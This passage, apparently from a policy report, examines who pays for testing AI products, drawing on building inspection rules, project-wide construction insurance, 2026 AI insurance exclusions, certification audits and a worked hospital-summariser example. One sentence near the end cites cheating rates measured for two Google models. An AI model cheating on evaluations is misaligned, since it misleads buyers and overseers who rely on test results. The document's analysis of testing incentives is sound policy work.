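The International Building Code, a model code that many US states and cities have adopted, deals with this problem by restricting who can hire the inspector. For certain critical work, such as structural steel and concrete, the owner or the owner's agent must hire an approved inspection agency. The contractor can't hire the agency unless it also owns the building. The agency reports to both the local building official and the project's lead designer, so the owner can't easily hide a bad result either.

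In an AI supply chain, the hospital is the closest match for the owner. It buys the finished product, it would bear much of the loss, and it can refuse to pay. Its inspector could examine the complete summariser but would need permission from the builder to see the summariser's instructions and from the fine-tuner to compare models. The hospital has to get these permissions before it signs the contract, because it has much less bargaining power afterwards.

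A small clinic can't afford its own inspector, and nobody is in the owner's position for a base model that thousands of firms use. The outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI don't fill this gap, because the developers invite them and negotiate what they may see and publish. A government agency or a large group of hospitals could act as the owner if it bought enough to insist on access. CSIS recommends that governments license independent organisations to check AI systems against auditable standards. A licence would help small buyers recognise a competent inspector. But if developers could choose among the licensed organisations, those organisations would still have a reason to be lenient, so the buyers or the regulator would need to choose the inspector.

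Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an insurance start-up, sets a safety standard, arranges audits against it and sells liability cover. Its co-founder Rune Kvist told Fortune (2025) that independent bodies, not Toyota, crash-test cars. An insurer loses money if its audit misses a serious fault, so it has more reason to be strict than an inspector who only collects a fee. But it also needs to sell policies, and a very strict audit would turn customers away.

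### One policy for the whole project

On some building projects, the owner buys a single insurance programme that covers the general contractor and the subcontractors. The owner may keep part of the risk, for example by accepting a high deductible, the amount it pays before the insurer pays anything. The actuary Allen explains that fewer claims then directly increase the profits of the programme's sponsor, in this case the owner. The owner therefore has a financial reason to prevent accidents at every firm on the site.

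It is less clear that these programmes reduce injuries. Glazner's team studied one at Denver's airport, with data on more than 32,000 workers and 31 million hours of work. They couldn't estimate its effect on injuries because they had no similar project without such a programme for comparison, and the national injury figures seemed unreliable.

Recorded injury rates at the airport were more than twice the national figures. Glazner attributes this mainly to fuller reporting, helped by the single insurance plan and an on-site clinic. Most of the difference came from minor injuries, which are the easiest to leave out of official records. The insurance programme therefore seems to have produced better injury records, whether or not it made the site safer.

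A university building project with a similar programme had 1.0 lost-time injuries per 200,000 hours worked, roughly a year's work for 100 people. *Safety is everyone's job* (McDonald, 2009) describes this as considerably below the industry's rate. But the university also considered safety when it awarded contracts, and managers were strongly committed to safety, so the insurance may have contributed little to the low rate.

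A hospital group could buy one insurance policy covering itself, the application builder and the fine-tuner. The firms would then have less reason to hide faults from one another in a dispute over who should pay. If the group carried much of the risk, it would have much the same reason to pay for the test as a hospital that owned the fine-tuner. But a fully covered fine-tuner would have even less reason of its own to test, so the group would have to make the test a condition of joining the policy. A base-model developer with thousands of customers would be unlikely to join a separate policy for each one.

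### AI insurance in 2026

Ordinary business insurance is becoming less useful for AI accidents. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced a generative AI exclusion that insurers can choose to add to general liability policies. According to Fenwick, a law firm, the exclusion removes cover for bodily injury and property damage caused by generative AI. CSIS reports that more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026 and that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests by April. Some of these insurers may never use the exclusions. AIG, for example, said it had no current plans to do so.

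An insurance exclusion leaves the loss with the firm that wanted coverage. A wealthy hospital might test more as a result, but a fine-tuner with few assets would still have little reason to test, and an injured patient would be less likely to be compensated.

Specialist insurers have started to sell AI cover, and some want evidence about the product first.

| Insurer | What it sells | What it checks |
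|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | Pays if an AI system performs below an agreed level | Evaluated the mortgage-screening tool it insures |
| AIUC | Up to $50 million of cover | Test results through its AIUC-1 certification |
| Beazley | Business cover that can include AI risks | Answers to questions about how the firm governs its AI |

AIUC-1 comes closest to a testing requirement. A firm needs quarterly red-teaming and annual reviews to be certified, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for UiPath*. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, says its agents went through 5,835 tests across 14 risk categories before it obtained insurance.

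That is about 417 tests per category, if they were evenly spread. If an agent passed all 417, and they were a random sample of real conversations, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.7%. These tests simulate attacks and known failures, so they probably find such faults more efficiently than a random sample would. But they are less likely to find a failure nobody has thought of, or to show whether busy doctors notice a missing allergy.

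Insurance without a testing condition can discourage testing. Suppose the hospital insures its full $3 million loss, and the fine-tuner's $40,000 test would reduce the chance of an accident from 5% to 3%. The test would cut the insurer's expected payment from $150,000 to $90,000, so the insurer could offer a discount of up to $60,000 to a hospital that proves the test was done. If the insurer can't verify testing, it has to charge every hospital the same premium, and the hospital saves nothing by paying for a test.

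CSIS describes research by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover instead of insisting on good security. The insurers set shallow requirements and enforced them inconsistently. AI insurers could do the same once more of them are competing for customers.

The available policies are also small compared with the worst losses. CSIS puts the limit of specialist cover at $25 million to $50 million per customer, while OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. An insurer with a $50 million limit has no more reason to test for a $10 billion disaster than for a $50 million one.

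### Sharing the cost of a base-model test

Insurers may be more useful for funding tests that help many customers. In the earlier example, 50 companies would each gain $5,000 from a $60,000 test of a base model, but voluntary groups tended to shrink to 13 members or disband. An insurer that covered the relevant losses of 13 of these companies would save $65,000 from the test, so it could buy the test without asking any of them to contribute.

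Car insurers have done something similar for decades. As CSIS notes, they paid for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which dates from 1959 and rates cars in crash tests. Its ratings have influenced how manufacturers design cars. AI insurers have a particularly strong reason to test base models, because one fault could produce claims from thousands of customers at once. They could also refuse to cover that risk, as many seem to be doing.

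Without an insurer, each customer could pledge a fixed amount, for example $1,500, due only if at least 40 of the 50 pledge, so that nobody risks paying for an unfinished test. But customers who expect 40 others to pledge could still hold back. A trade association that already collects fees from most of the 50 could avoid this problem by paying for the test from its general budget. It would need the developer to agree to fix what the test finds, because a shared report of an unfixed fault is worth much less.

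### Choosing suppliers by their safety record

Buyers can also refuse suppliers with a poor record. CII (2003), a construction research organisation, lists carefully selecting safe contractors among the practices that can help owners improve safety. At Denver's airport, contractors who always considered a subcontractor's insurance rating before hiring it had lower lost-time injury rates. This rating compares a firm's past claims with those expected for its kind of work.

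A firm's past record may be a poor guide to its next job, though. Glazner found no correlation between injury rates on different airport contracts held by the same company. Contractors who check ratings may simply be more careful in other ways too.

AI products from one company can differ just as much, as Gray Swan's cheating rates for two Google models showed. A hospital should therefore ask for test results on the exact version it plans to buy and treat the company's reputation as supporting evidence at most. It also shouldn't reward a supplier merely for reporting few incidents.

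### A procedure for one missing test

A buyer, insurer or regulator can use the same five steps for any test. The figures below continue the example of the notes summariser.

1. **Find the missing test.** Start with a serious failure, list the tests that could catch it, and look for a dated result on the current version. For the omitted allergy, suppose nobody has compared the model before and after its medical training.

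2. **Find the cause.** Ask the firm for unpublished results under a confidentiality agreement, because the test may already exist. If it doesn't, ask whether the firm knew about the fault, has the necessary access and skill, and would lose enough to care. Here the fine-tuner understands the risk and can run the test, but its liability cap means it would save only $500.

3. **Find the cheapest firm that can run it properly.** Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* gives model providers the main responsibility for safety evaluations, with fine-tuners and application builders in support. That is a reasonable starting point for faults in the base model, but this fault comes from the fine-tuning. The fine-tuner can test for it for $40,000, and the hospital would need $150,000.

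4. **Decide who should pay.** Look first for a firm that would save more than the test costs. The hospital would save $60,000, so it can offer the fine-tuner $50,000. If no single firm saves enough, try an insurer or a group of customers. If most of the benefit goes to patients who can't join the deal, a contract probably won't be enough, and a legal duty to test or greater liability may be necessary.

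5. **Demand proof before paying in full.** The hospital pays $10,000 at the start and $40,000 after its expert has rerun a sample for $5,000. A fine-tuner that faked the test would make $5,000, compared with $10,000 from doing it properly. The hospital comes out $5,000 ahead, and its contract requires a new test the next time the fine-tuner changes the weights.
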